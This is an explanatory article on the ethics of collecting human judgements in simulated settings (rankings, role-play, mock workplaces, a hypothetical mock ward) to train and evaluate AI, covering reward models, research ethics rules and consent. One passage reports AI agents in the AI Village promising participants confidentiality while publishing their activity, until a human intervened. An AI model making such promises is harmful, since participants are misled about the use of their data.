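# The ethics of using people's judgements in simulated settings to train and evaluate AI

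## How judgements made in simulated settings become AI data

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems use human judgement to teach a system what a good answer or action looks like, and to check afterwards whether it has learned. Some of that judgement comes from ordinary life, as when a user clicks a thumbs-up button, and some comes from situations that a researcher or company has arranged, such as a role-play, a mock workplace, a virtual-reality scene, or a written scenario with a question at the end. These arranged situations are called simulated settings because they stand in for real ones. The people who supply the judgements are participants, whether they are volunteers in a university study or workers whom a company pays by the hour. Their recorded choices, ratings, verdicts and reasons are judgement data.

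As in other experiments on people, researchers can mislead participants, upset them, or use their words in ways they never agreed to. People may also judge differently in a simulated setting than they would in a real one, and a system trained on those judgements would then learn from misleading data even if everyone behaved well. A less familiar question is whether researchers should treat deliberation, the weighing of reasons before a judgement, as data to collect. Some philosophers have gone further and asked whether an isolated person's long reflection could define what an AI should value.

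### The main arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, a participant reads several answers from a model and says which are better. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. This is a mild simulation because the contractor has to judge on behalf of an imagined user. She has usually not asked the question herself and will not act on the answer.

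Companies now pay specialists for similar work. Mercor, a firm that recruits them for AI developers, puts average pay at $105 an hour, according to CBS News' *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*. One listing offered up to $350 an hour for a psychiatry expert to write clinical scenarios and check a model's outputs against evidence-based standards. The person hired would both create the simulated setting and make judgements within it. Listings usually omit the developer's name, and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements.

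Improvised role-play produces speech and feeling rather than a ranking. Handshake, a recruitment platform for students that now also sells training data, has sought performers to act out scenarios together by video call, according to Laurence's article for the French site Mac4Ever, *Des acteurs recrutés pour apprendre les émotions humaines à l’IA*.

Handshake also builds mock workplaces. Huxiu's *一家校园招聘平台，一年多出10亿美元的AI训练生意* (2026), a Chinese article based on a podcast with the company's chief executive, Garrett Lord, describes how. Handshake finds doctors, lawyers and engineers, who recreate the files, software and tools of their own jobs and help set tasks with checkable results and grading criteria. An AI agent, a model that carries out a series of actions instead of giving a single answer, can then practise the job in this copy. Developers call such a copy a sandbox if they close it off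 so that nothing done inside it should affect anything outside.

The demand arises because some expert work leaves little public record. Programmers post their work on sites such as GitHub, and a computer can check whether code runs. A petroleum engineer who combines well data, old files and specialist software to decide on the next step leaves very little that a developer could download. By Lord's account, Handshake's AI business grew from nothing to about $1 billion in revenue in little more than a year, with 60 to 70 percent of it going to the experts. These are a chief executive's own figures, reported second-hand, so they are better treated as a rough indication of scale.

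Staged experiments pair a participant with an AI partner. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) recruited people to play a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen, with several artificial players, and asked which partners they preferred. The researchers had trained their own agents without human play and used the participants' judgements only for testing.

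Organised deliberation is the most elaborate arrangement, because participants' views may change while researchers are collecting them. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, asked small groups in the United Kingdom for written opinions on contested political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, participants judged and criticised the drafts, and the model revised them. The researchers used participants' judgements of such drafts to train the system to predict which statements people would accept.

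### An invented case: the mock ward

In a hypothetical case, a developer invites thirty nurses to spend two days in a mock hospital ward, with actors and mannequins as patients. The nurses do triage, deciding who needs care first, and explain their reasoning aloud as they work. The developer records what they say and uses it to train an assistant that will advise nurses on real wards.

Hospitals already train staff in mock wards. In this two-day exercise, the developer has added microphones so that the recordings can be used to train AI. A nurse can still learn from her mistakes, as she would in ordinary training, but the AI may also learn from them, and this could affect patients she will never meet.

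### Three routes from a judgement to a system

The developer could use the recordings as demonstrations to train the assistant. Each recording is split into a situation (three patients, their symptoms, the time of night) and a response (what the nurse said and did). Training then adjusts the model so that the nurse's response becomes more probable in that situation. Ouyang and colleagues also started this way, with contractors writing example answers for the system to imitate before they ranked anything. The developer doesn't need to know why a response was good to train on it, but this method also can't separate a nurse's clinical skill from whatever she did only because she was in a mock ward.

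Comparisons take a longer path. Suppose the assistant drafts two replies about the same patient, and 24 of the 30 nurses prefer reply A to reply B. The developer uses choices like these to train a reward model, a second model whose job is to predict which output people would prefer. It assigns each reply a single number, the reward, written r. The Bradley-Terry formula, which takes its name from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, converts the gap between two rewards into a probability:

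P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here exp is the exponential function. If the two replies have the same reward, the gap is zero, exp(0) is 1, and the probability is one half. If reply A has a reward 1.386 higher than reply B, then exp(−1.386) is 0.25, and 1 divided by 1.25 gives 0.80, which matches the 80% of nurses who chose A. The gap is 1.386 because the nurses split 24 to 6, which is odds of 4 to 1, and 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. Doubling the gap squares the odds to 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. Adding ten to every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the gap.

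Training runs this calculation backwards, estimating the rewards from the recorded choices. For each choice, the reward model incurs a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to that choice. At a gap of 1.386, the penalty is 0.22 when a nurse picks A and 1.61 when a nurse picks B. If these thirty choices were all the data, the total penalty would be smallest at exactly that gap. In practice, the model is trained on a great many pairs, few of them judged by thirty people, and has to generalise from the text of the replies. Rankings are an efficient source of such pairs, since an ordering of four outputs contains six pairs and an ordering of nine contains 36. Once the reward model predicts choices well enough, the developer trains the assistant, by trial and error, to write replies that earn a high reward.

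The formula discards much of the information in the nurses' judgements. The six nurses who chose B may have seen something the other 24 missed, or their attention may have slipped, but the result is the same either way. It would also be 1.386 if all thirty nurses had been torn and each had leaned towards A four times in five. The formula leaves out the nurses' reasons, which were the point of asking them to think aloud. A developer who wants those reasons has to keep them as demonstrations or store them separately.

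Developers can also use verdicts as the standard for evaluating a finished system. A panel of senior nurses might decide the correct order for each set of patients in the mock ward, and the developer could then score each new version of the assistant against that answer key. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. It distinguishes between human judgement used to build a dataset, to rate a model's output, and to measure how well people do the same task. An error in an answer key is arguably worse than an error in one of thousands of demonstrations, because it marks down every system that gets the case right.

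Testing and training overlap, however. In Handshake's mock workplaces, the expert's grading criteria determine whether an agent has done a task properly, and a developer can use that result directly as a reward in training. Huxiu also mentions an automated grader called Gandalf, which Handshake hopes will reduce its reliance on human graders. If that works, a participant's standards could still be used to train a system long after she has left.

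### What research ethics asks for

Rules about research on people are much older than the use of their judgements to train and evaluate AI. In the Tuskegee syphilis study, US government doctors followed the disease in Black men without treating them. Scandals of this kind led Congress to create a national commission in 1974, which issued the Belmont Report on April 18, 1979. The report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services keeps online as *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles.

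Respect for persons requires researchers to treat people as autonomous agents, who enter research voluntarily and with adequate information, and to protect those with limited autonomy. Beneficence requires researchers to do no harm, and to maximize possible benefits and minimize possible harms. Justice requires a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of research.

The principles raise fairly concrete questions about the mock ward. Do the nurses know that the developer is training an assistant, and could they refuse to take part without trouble from an employer? Is staging a death on the ward worth the distress it may cause? Who benefits if the nurses come from poor hospitals and the assistant is used in wealthy ones?

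The commissioners also wrote that to respect someone's autonomy is to give weight to her "considered opinions and choices", a definition especially relevant to judgement data. The developer in the mock ward wants the nurses' considered opinions about patients and pays close attention to them, but could still ignore what the nurses think about being recorded.

In 2024, a team at NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed that anyone doing research with human subjects for AI should follow all three principles, while noting that the federal regulations built on them do not bind industry as such. On justice, the Belmont commissioners worried mostly about drawing the wrong people into research. The NIST team added that an AI dataset can also do harm by leaving people out, as when a face recognition system works less well for groups that its training data lacked. McKee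 (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, adds accountability as a fourth principle because of the role of companies. Participants have far less money, legal help and knowledge than a large technology firm, and a confidentiality agreement may scare them out of reporting a risk even where its terms would allow them to.

### How often researchers report these safeguards

McKee, who works at Google DeepMind, used a language model to search 9,556 papers from two large AI conferences, AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022), for those that had collected original data from people. The search found 838, or 8.8%. He then used the model to check whether each of these papers reported an independent ethics review, informed consent and payment.

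| Share of papers with participants that report | AAAI, 2021–2023 | NeurIPS, 2021–2022 | Both, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| an ethics review | 9.9% | 53.6% | 25.8% |
| informed consent | 2.6% | 43.8% | 17.5% |
| payment | 19.5% | 33.6% | 24.6% |

According to McKee's abstract, each of the three practices appears in fewer than one paper in four, which very slightly understates the figure for ethics review. The final version dates from 2024 and the newest papers it covers are from 2023, so the figures describe the field just as chatbots were becoming a mass product. McKee made spot checks and removed a few false positives, but the model could still have missed a study that mentions its participants in only one sentence deep in the text.

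More importantly, the lack of an ethics statement does not prove that researchers skipped the required safeguards. *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!* (Besançon and Isenberg, 2026) describes how publishers and institutions investigated some of Besançon and Isenberg's own papers for lacking ethics statements. The papers were cleared because the researchers had followed the relevant procedures without reporting them, or because no such procedures existed. The paper also provides a newer count than McKee's, from the neighbouring field of data visualisation. Of 255 papers from the main conference in 2024 and 2025, 189 involved human participants. Only 26 of those (13.8%) reported both ethics approval and informed consent, and six of the 26 also gave an approval number. The two counts are not directly comparable, since Besançon and Isenberg required both statements from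 the same paper, but they give no sign that under-reporting was limited to AI or ended in 2023.

Some of the silence comes from researchers deciding that the rules do not apply. McKee's count includes annotators, the people who label or rate data, and many AI researchers do not regard annotators as research subjects. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), for example, the researchers answered "not applicable" to a conference's question about ethics review because, they said, their annotation work was "innocuous". They may well be right about their own study, but they judged the risk themselves, and independent review exists so that researchers are not the only ones who do.

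The gap between NeurIPS and AAAI is weak evidence that conferences can fix this by asking researchers about it. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with questions about participants' instructions, risks, review-board approval and wages, as Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023) describe in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*. The NeurIPS papers in McKee's sample all date from that year or later, and they do much better than the AAAI papers. But the two conferences may differ in other ways, and the NeurIPS papers also do better on consent, which the participant questions did not mention.

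In language research, by contrast, the checklist that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) introduced in 2022 probably did not improve reporting much. Kunilovskaya and colleagues examined 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025, and found that reporting was already improving before the checklist and improved more slowly afterwards. They measured how fully researchers described the annotation, not whether anyone had reviewed its ethics, and they do not claim that the checklist caused the slowdown.

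*Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examines 3,214 completed checklists from EMNLP 2025, a leading natural language processing conference, and gives reason to expect little from the current form. In the main track, when researchers answered "no" to a question and were supposed to explain why, 44.9% wrote ten words or fewer, or nothing. "Yes" answers were less than a third as common in the section on human annotators as elsewhere, but this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes papers that used no annotators.

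Researchers tend to report the practical side of annotation. In Kunilovskaya and colleagues' sample, researchers described how they found their annotators for 90.4% of tasks, but described any training for only 18.7% and the annotation guidelines for 34.1%. The true rates may be lower, because the search favoured papers that emphasised annotation. Researchers who used people to rate a model's output gave less detail than those who were building a dataset, particularly about recruitment, pay, training and quality checks. As a result, readers of many published claims that one model is better than another cannot find out who the judges were or what they were told to look for.

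## Research subject, worker or both

Researchers who skip ethics review for annotation often do so because they see annotators as workers rather than research subjects. This classification affects how annotators are protected. An independent board normally reviews a study involving research subjects before it starts, including its risks and its plan for informed consent. Workers rely on their contracts and labour law. Some participants are covered by both sets of rules, and some by neither.

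### The Common Rule definition

In the United States, whether people who provide these judgements are research subjects, workers or both depends first on the Common Rule, a policy on human research that many federal departments share. The government's online text, eCFR's *Protection of Human Subjects* (current to June 4, 2026), defines a human subject in the same words as the official printed edition, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020).

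The rule covers only research, meaning systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Development, testing and evaluation can all count, so much AI work qualifies. But a company that only wants to improve its own product could argue that it isn't seeking generalizable knowledge.

A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains or uses certain information in the course of research. A person can become one when the investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. Interaction includes communication, so a rating task on a website very probably qualifies. Intervention includes changing a person's surroundings for research purposes, as a developer does by building a mock workplace.

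Someone also becomes a subject, even without contact, if an investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about her. Private information includes anything she gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect to stay out of public view, such as a medical record. It is identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose it is.

Both routes depend on the words "about whom". The information collected must be about the individual, but the study's conclusions need not be. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2022) gives the example of a trial that measures particular patients' blood pressure to learn how a treatment affects everyone with their disease. The patients are subjects because the measurements are about them.

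The rule is also limited to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates and, as Kaushik and colleagues add, to institutions that have agreed to follow it. It therefore usually does not cover a company that pays for its own annotation study, even though it would cover a university team doing the same study on a federal grant. *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, from PRIM&R, an American association for research ethics professionals, lists commercial ownership of data among the main reasons much AI research escapes oversight. State and foreign laws can still apply, since the Common Rule leaves them in place.

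Even covered research may be exempt from most of the requirements. Surveys, interviews and brief, harmless tasks can qualify if, for example, the researcher records the answers in a way that does not readily identify anyone. Kaushik and colleagues say that a review board must certify the exemption and that researchers cannot declare it themselves, but the clause they cite gives boards authority over exempt research only where the rule makes a limited review a condition of the exemption. A university may still require certification as its own policy.

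### Whether a rating is about the rater

Much of the debate concerns crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In a typical project they mark the nouns and verbs in a text, and researchers train a model on the result. Although the researchers interact with the workers and use the information they supply, as they would with research subjects, Kaushik and colleagues argue that the workers are not subjects because the information is about the text.

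They argue that people who do the same task should be classified the same way, whether they are crowdworkers or researchers. Researchers often do this kind of labelling themselves. For instance, one team hired crowdworkers to highlight the passages that justify a document's label, while another did the highlighting itself. By their argument, either both groups are research subjects or both belong to the research team.

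Kaushik and colleagues give three reasons for counting people who label data as members of the research team rather than as subjects. A researcher who labels a text does not seem to be experimenting on herself. Researchers use the labels as a tool for producing knowledge and do not study them as evidence. And if supplying useful information were enough to make someone a subject, every member of every laboratory would be one, which is absurd.

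The symmetry argument works well for labelling nouns and verbs, where the right answer does not depend on the annotator, but less well for preferences. When a contractor chooses reply A over reply B, the developer records that this person preferred A. The developer collects many such choices to predict what people in general would prefer, much as a doctor uses individual blood pressures to learn about a population. Symmetry does not help here because a researcher who recorded her own tastes and analysed them as evidence of human taste would be experimenting on herself, and Kaushik and colleagues accept that self-experimentation clearly falls within the rule.

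A developer could reply that it doesn't want the rater's tastes, since it may give her a written standard to apply and treat disagreement between raters as error. A psychiatrist who checks a model's advice against clinical guidelines, for example, is doing something close to marking an exam. This is a good reply for tasks with a detailed standard, but an instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" leaves the rater to decide what counts as helpful, and she uses her own values to do so. The common defence that a study is "about the model" is therefore inadequate, because the study can still depend on information about people.

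Review boards disagree about what counts as human subjects research. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which says that interviews about things, products or policies may fall outside the definition, such as asking students about cafeteria menus. Loyola University's board counts any project in which the researcher interacts with participants and intends to publish the data. The same rating study could therefore need review at Loyola but not at Whittier.

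HHS asked SACHRP, its advisory committee on research protections, whether AI research on identifiable private information satisfies the "about whom" wording. The committee sent the health secretary a recommendation on AI in October 2022, but HHS's *2022 SACHRP Recommendations* (2022) states that such documents are advisory and do not represent official policy.

### When the question changes after collection

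A participant's status can also depend on what researchers later do with her answers. Kaushik and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of crowdworkers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and another group earned a further 15 cents for every question that fooled an AI model. The task was ordinary dataset work, but the workers were clearly subjects because the researchers compared how the two groups behaved.

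One team can collect the questions and another can study the workers. Several teams have released large question-answering datasets with an anonymous code for each crowdworker. Geva and colleagues later used such datasets to show that models trained on some workers' answers did poorly on other workers' answers. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text. They had no contact with the workers and didn't have their names, while the teams that had dealt with the workers had not studied them. Ethics review may not have been required for either project, although a single team doing both would have needed it.

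Kaushik and colleagues call this a loophole, because researchers can avoid oversight without changing anything that happens to participants. Anonymous codes reduce the harm from later analysis, but nobody has checked how the first team treated the workers. This matters more when the task is unpleasant. In one project, crowdworkers tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers sorted the language by type of offence. A later team could use the records to study which workers were most inclined to be abusive, or most skilled at it.

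Kaushik and colleagues propose adding one word to the rule, so that a person would also be a subject if the researcher "releases" the information. As of June 2026 the rule still covered only researchers who use, study or analyse the information. The amendment would miss a team that never publishes its data and splits its work into two protocols, one for collection and one for analysis. For such cases, they suggest that boards review all the planned studies together. This is difficult because machine learning researchers often think of their questions only after seeing the data.

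### What researchers have done in practice

In *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, Hawkins and Mittelstadt examined how often papers that used crowdworkers disclosed an ethics review. They searched papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and read the likely matches. They also read AI papers that used Mechanical Turk and appeared in journals published by Springer. For comparison, they included one year of Springer's psychology papers and one year of papers from CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction.

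| Papers disclosing an ethics review | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 0 of 24 | 0 of 37 | 6 of 34 | 9 of 48 | – |
| ICLR | 0 of 11 | 0 of 30 | 2 of 23 | 1 of 40 | 3 of 24 |
| Springer AI journals | 4 of 86 | 4 of 66 | 6 of 47 | 16 of 76 | – |
| CHI | – | – | – | – | 28 of 66 |
| Springer psychology journals | – | – | – | 193 of 268 | – |

The 19% for NeurIPS in 2021 is far below McKee's 53.6%, but his count was not limited to crowdwork, so the difference does not show that either figure is wrong.

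Differences in the work explain part of the gap between AI and psychology. Nearly all the psychology papers (95%) studied the behaviour of crowdworkers, whereas 70% of the papers at the two AI conferences asked crowdworkers to evaluate something, usually a model's output. Ten of the 22 NeurIPS papers that studied behaviour disclosed an ethics review. By subtraction, only five of the other 121 NeurIPS papers did, or about 4%. Researchers at NeurIPS seem to have made roughly the distinction that Kaushik and colleagues recommend, treating people they studied as subjects and people who rated outputs as staff.

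AI researchers drew the line between research subjects and workers loosely. Twelve of the 22 behavioural papers disclosed no ethics review, and none of the nine from ICLR disclosed one. In psychology, 73% of behavioural papers did. Hawkins and Mittelstadt found that disclosures fell short across types of institution, so companies' unfamiliarity with research ethics does not easily explain the gap.

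Conference rules did little to increase disclosure of ethics review. ICLR's 2021 code of ethics includes annotators among human subjects and says that researchers should assess and report the need for approval, but only four of the 64 crowdwork papers from 2021 and 2022 disclosed a review. At NeurIPS, disclosure of payment rose from 12% in 2020 to 54% in 2021, when a new checklist included a question about it, but disclosure of ethics review barely changed. The checklist requested links to board approvals "if applicable", and a researcher who believes that raters are not human subjects can honestly conclude that the request does not apply.

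Few AI papers describe their crowdworkers. Demographic details appeared in 9% of the NeurIPS papers and 3% of the ICLR papers, compared with 90% in psychology. This omission fits the idea that raters are interchangeable instruments. But if raters' values shape their ratings, readers need to know something about the raters to judge the data.

### What ethics review and labour law each protect

Before approving a covered study that isn't exempt, a review board must find that the researchers have minimised the risks, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the benefits, that the selection of subjects is fair, and that the arrangements for consent and privacy are suitable. The board needs at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may not vote on it. Because the review takes place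 before the study begins, it doesn't depend on a participant being harmed and complaining.

The approval criteria in the eCFR text do not cover fair wages, working hours or whether someone can be dismissed. Under these criteria, the board also should not consider the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research. An expert may worry that she is training a system that will replace her profession or give dangerous advice to strangers, but the board is supposed to leave both worries out when it weighs the study's risks and benefits.

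Labour law covers matters such as pay, hours and safety, but it is less concerned with the purpose of the work. An employer doesn't ordinarily need an independent committee's approval before giving staff a new task. An employee who dislikes the purpose may have to give up her income to leave, whereas a research subject is supposed to be able to refuse without a penalty.

Kaushik and colleagues propose that raters who are not research subjects should be covered by rules on employment, workplace safety and other labour practices instead of ethics review. This seems reasonable in principle, because ethics boards are poorly suited to policing wages. But Hawkins and Mittelstadt point out that crowdworkers often have no employment contract, and that the people who post tasks can reject finished work for unclear reasons. Taking such workers out of ethics review may therefore leave them with very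 little protection unless labour rules cover them in practice.

Skilled workers can also be unsure whether they are research subjects. In *Was I in a "STEM PhD" Human Data Farm?*, Shabram describes answering a recruiter who wanted an astrophysicist for part-time work with a leading AI laboratory, apparently in the winter of 2024–25. After an AI interviewed her, she joined an onboarding call to which about 40 people had been invited. She asked whether they would be validating models or taking part in human subjects research, and whether the laboratory would collect data on how they reasoned. By her account, the laboratory's representative laughed, made a couple of jokes and did not say yes or no.

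The organisers then said that participants must work at least 20 hours a week and that software would monitor their screens while they logged time. Shabram came to believe that she was in human subjects research, though she also writes that she knew she was free to leave. This is one person's account of an unnamed company. The company may well have been legally able to deny that it was doing such research, since it probably had no federal funding for the project and could have said that it wanted correct solutions to science problems. Yet if it was collecting the experts' reasoning to reproduce it, her question about data was fair and deserved a direct answer, whether or not the Common Rule applied.

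Under the federal definition, a paid worker can also be a research subject. The definition depends on the information and what the researcher does with it, so a company could pay someone properly for her ratings and also study how she makes them.

### Who answers for a study that AI agents run

The Common Rule refers to an investigator, "whether professional or student", which presumably meant a person. AI agents have since begun to do some of an investigator's work.

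AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* describes an attempt by AI agents to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it. The agents had two weeks and worked in the AI Village, a public project in which several agents pursue a shared goal. They promised participants confidentiality, although the Village publishes its activity. A human named Zak noticed the contradiction, and the agents replaced the promise with a warning that anyone could see the responses.

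The study failed for other reasons. The agents needed 126 responses and got 39. They had asked for the last digit of each participant's birth year to assign people to 18 versions of the experiment, but never set up the assignment, so they could not do the planned analysis. The participants had given their time and some personal information for nothing. AI Digest's account does not mention an ethics review, but a language model wrote the account, and it carries a warning about possible inaccuracies.

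The confidentiality promise was the agents' mistake, but a participant cannot discipline an agent or claim compensation from it. The people who set the goal, supplied the accounts and published the results could have prevented the mistake, so it makes sense to hold them responsible. The Common Rule similarly holds institutions responsible for compliance in the research it covers, and a person with authority to act for the institution must sign an assurance that accepts the obligations.

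*Virtuous Machines* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a more careful arrangement, in which an AI system designed a psychology study and recruited participants through the online platform Prolific. The study enrolled 288 people and tested their visual memory and their ability to rotate shapes in the mind. The researchers present the work as evidence of autonomous science, and several of them work for Explore Science, the company that built the system.

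Humans still controlled the steps that matter most to participants. An Australian ethics committee approved the work, and the system could use only tasks within that approval. The researchers supplied the information sheet and consent form with the experiment. A person checked the study and launched it by hand, and two experimenters monitored messages from participants while it ran. Another operator could skip the manual check, since Wehr and colleagues say the system could have published the study with a single command.

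The system also developed two further studies with their own hypotheses, and tested both on the answers that the same 288 people had given for the original study. The ethics approval covered all three studies. Without such approval, a system that can generate hypotheses with little effort would make it much easier to fall into the loophole in the Common Rule, because the collected answers could be used indefinitely to investigate new questions about the participants.

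### The mock ward under these rules

The thirty nurses in the mock ward are living individuals, and the developer interacts with them and arranges their surroundings. Whether the Common Rule covers them depends first on who runs the exercise. The rule probably doesn't apply if a private company pays for it alone, but it probably does if a university hospital runs it on a federal grant and plans to publish what it learns.

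The nurses are research subjects if the developer compares their choices in the simulated ward with their choices on real shifts, or checks whether they get worse as they tire, because that information is clearly about them. For the decisions alone, the developer could plausibly say that the recordings are about triage rather than the nurses, since its own clinicians could have supplied them. But the nurses also explain their reasoning aloud, and the developer wants to capture how experienced nurses think, which makes that claim weaker.

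An exemption would be hard to get for the ward as planned. The rule's exemption for harmless behavioural tasks covers only those that are brief and unlikely to embarrass anyone. The ward does not clearly qualify, because nurses would be watched making decisions for two days while actors play patients who may die. A recording of a serious mistake could also damage a nurse's career, and people could still recognise her voice if her name were removed.

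The nurses may be workers as well as research subjects, especially if their hospital sends them during paid hours. Labour law would then cover their pay and safety, but they might find it hard to refuse a manager's request. A review board must require extra safeguards when subjects are likely to be vulnerable to coercion or undue influence. Here it could insist that the nurses volunteer directly to the researchers, and that their managers never see the recordings or learn who declined.

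## Consent when later uses are open

Much paid judgement work probably never goes before a review board, so a participant's agreement is often the main safeguard. That agreement counts as informed consent only if someone tells her the relevant facts and she understands them, is competent to decide, and decides voluntarily.

Consent also has a limited scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes it as agreement to an action "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor examine him for testicular cancer has not agreed to the same touch for any other purpose. In the mock ward, a nurse might sign a form that lets the developer use her recordings "for training" and assume this means training nurses rather than AI.

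How much consent is needed to collect judgement data depends partly on what consent is for. If it is meant to protect people's health and welfare, very little is needed from a contractor who ranks harmless replies. If it is meant to respect autonomy, she may have a complaint even if she is not harmed, because her rankings helped build a product she would never have chosen to work on. The encyclopedia also discusses consent as a guard against deceit, coercion and exploitation. On that view, a developer's secrecy is a concern even when the task is trivial. Each rationale has counterexamples in medicine, and there is little reason to expect any one of them to cover every kind of data work.

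### When the client is secret

Recruiters often withhold the developer's name and require non-disclosure agreements. Handshake, which runs a fellowship that pays students and researchers to evaluate models, tells universities that the secrecy is due to confidentiality agreements with its clients, which it describes only as leading laboratories that build general-purpose language models. Fellows work as independent contractors for $30 to $125 an hour, and Handshake and the laboratories own whatever fellows create on the programme's official channels. Handshake promises to state the pay before a fellow accepts a project and to explain the expected commitment at the start. Fellows may decline individual projects, but they learn much less about what will come of their work than about the job itself.

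Developers have some reason to keep their identity secret, since a competitor could infer from the experts they hire which weaknesses they are trying to fix. Temporary workers in other industries don't always know the final client either. But a developer's identity can be a good reason to refuse to take part, for example if a participant objects to its military contracts or safety record, or works for one of its rivals.

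A recruiter could name the developer after the participant signs a confidentiality agreement and before she commits to the work. If it cannot name the developer even then, it could describe the permitted uses. A competitor would learn little from a promise that the client will use transcripts but not voices, or will not resell recordings. Leaving out facts that would change someone's decision can amount to deception, and whether people can agree in advance to be deceived is a further problem.

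Non-disclosure agreements also affect people who later consider the job. People usually learn that a job is bad from those who have done it, so if a broad agreement frightens former participants into silence, newcomers have to rely on the recruiter's description.

### What Handshake told improvisers

Handshake's *Improv Actor*, a job listing from March 2026, offered performers $74 an hour for remote contract work with "one of the leading AI companies". They would improvise video scenes from light prompts, and Handshake promised them plenty of creative freedom. It wanted people who could recognise, express and shift between emotions convincingly.

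The listing contains only a vague statement of purpose. A passage about "disciplinary and research expertise", which Handshake may have written for other kinds of expert, mentions testing the limits of leading models' understanding and tasks that will benefit the next frontier model. A performer could not tell whether the client wanted her words, her voice, her face or all three, or whether it was teaching a model to recognise sadness in a caller or to sound sad itself. The listing also does not specify whether a system could imitate a particular performer, how long the client would keep any recordings, or whether it could pass them on.

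Field (2026), in *AI companies want to harvest improv actors’ skills to train AI*, reported that Handshake declined to comment. She also quoted performers on Reddit who were guessing at the project's purpose. One thought it would train video generators. Another thought it would teach models to hold a conversation, and had planned to "sabotage the inputs". This single anonymous comment suggests a practical reason for openness, because people who distrust a project can easily give it bad data.

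Handshake may have told performers more after they applied than it did in the job listing. It tells universities that project leads explain the details after accepting a fellow. A performer could still refuse at that point, but she would already have uploaded a résumé and verified her identity.

Handshake AI's *Privacy Policy* (2025), at least in its May version, would not have settled the matter either. By taking part in a video call with other users, a person consents to Handshake storing the recording. She will see a notice when recording starts, and if she doesn't consent she "should leave the meeting". A performer who leaves a session presumably loses the work, so refusing is harder for her than for someone on an ordinary call. Handshake may share account information, including recorded interviews and an AI analysis of them, with its customers. The policy's list of uses does not mention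 training a customer's model, but it allows other purposes that Handshake describes when it collects the data.

Consent terms can be more precise. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, drew up the *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (2024) as a contract form for a voice technology company. The form defines the product as a base model that no listener should be able to recognise as a particular performer. The company may use recordings to create that model and must bargain with the union over any other use. If it sells the model, the performers' consent lapses until the buyer accepts the same obligations. The published form is unsigned, and its term ended in October 2025 unless the parties extended it. Even so, a union and a company could use a similar form to specify the uses of a voice in a few pages.

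### Understanding and competence

A participant can know the intended use and still not foresee how it will affect them. In *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral*, Skinner (2026) interviewed Courtney Goffney, an actress who won the role of Emma through an audition. Nuance Labs used her likeness for Emma, an avatar that converses in real time, and strangers began to recognise Goffney in public. When asked what response she had expected, she said, "I don't even know what I assumed." She seemed to enjoy the attention, and nothing in the interview suggests that the company misled her. But when she agreed, she could hardly have considered a change in her life that neither she nor the company had predicted.

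Participants may also not realise that they are agreeing to two different things. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping*, on the use of sensor data in mental health research, describes a "consent misconception" in which people don't distinguish taking part in a study from letting others process their personal data. The nurses could make the same mistake. A nurse may be glad to spend two days practising triage but not want to contribute to a commercial assistant. The developer should ask her about each separately, and ideally let her take part without giving up the recordings.

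Philosophers disagree about how much a person has to understand to consent. Some think she only needs a fair opportunity to understand, so a participant who skips a clear explanation is responsible for what she misses. Others think she must actually understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends a modest duty between these views: a researcher who discovers that someone has misunderstood a crucial risk should make some effort to explain it again. The developer can discover such a misunderstanding only by checking. It could ask each nurse to say in her own words what the assistant will do, and correct her if she describes a tool for teaching students.

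Competence is the ability to weigh options and decide by one's own values. Most professionals who do judgement work have it, though they don't always use it when given a consent form. In *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022) tested whether ordinary people think consent is valid when someone has this ability but doesn't use it. For the first of their three studies, they recruited 450 people online and kept the 364 who passed attention checks. Each read a story about someone who agreed to surgery, sex or a police search. Depending on the version, the person thought the decision through, could have done so but didn't, or was incapable of doing so.

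People were less likely to regard consent as valid when the person in the story lacked the capacity to decide, but not when the person had that capacity and failed to use it. Ordinary opinion therefore seems to support treating a careless click as consent. But the stories concerned fairly familiar events, and a participant may be careless about a data licence partly because someone has written it to be hard to read. Opinion about when consent is valid also doesn't establish how much effort a developer owes to people who are about to sign.

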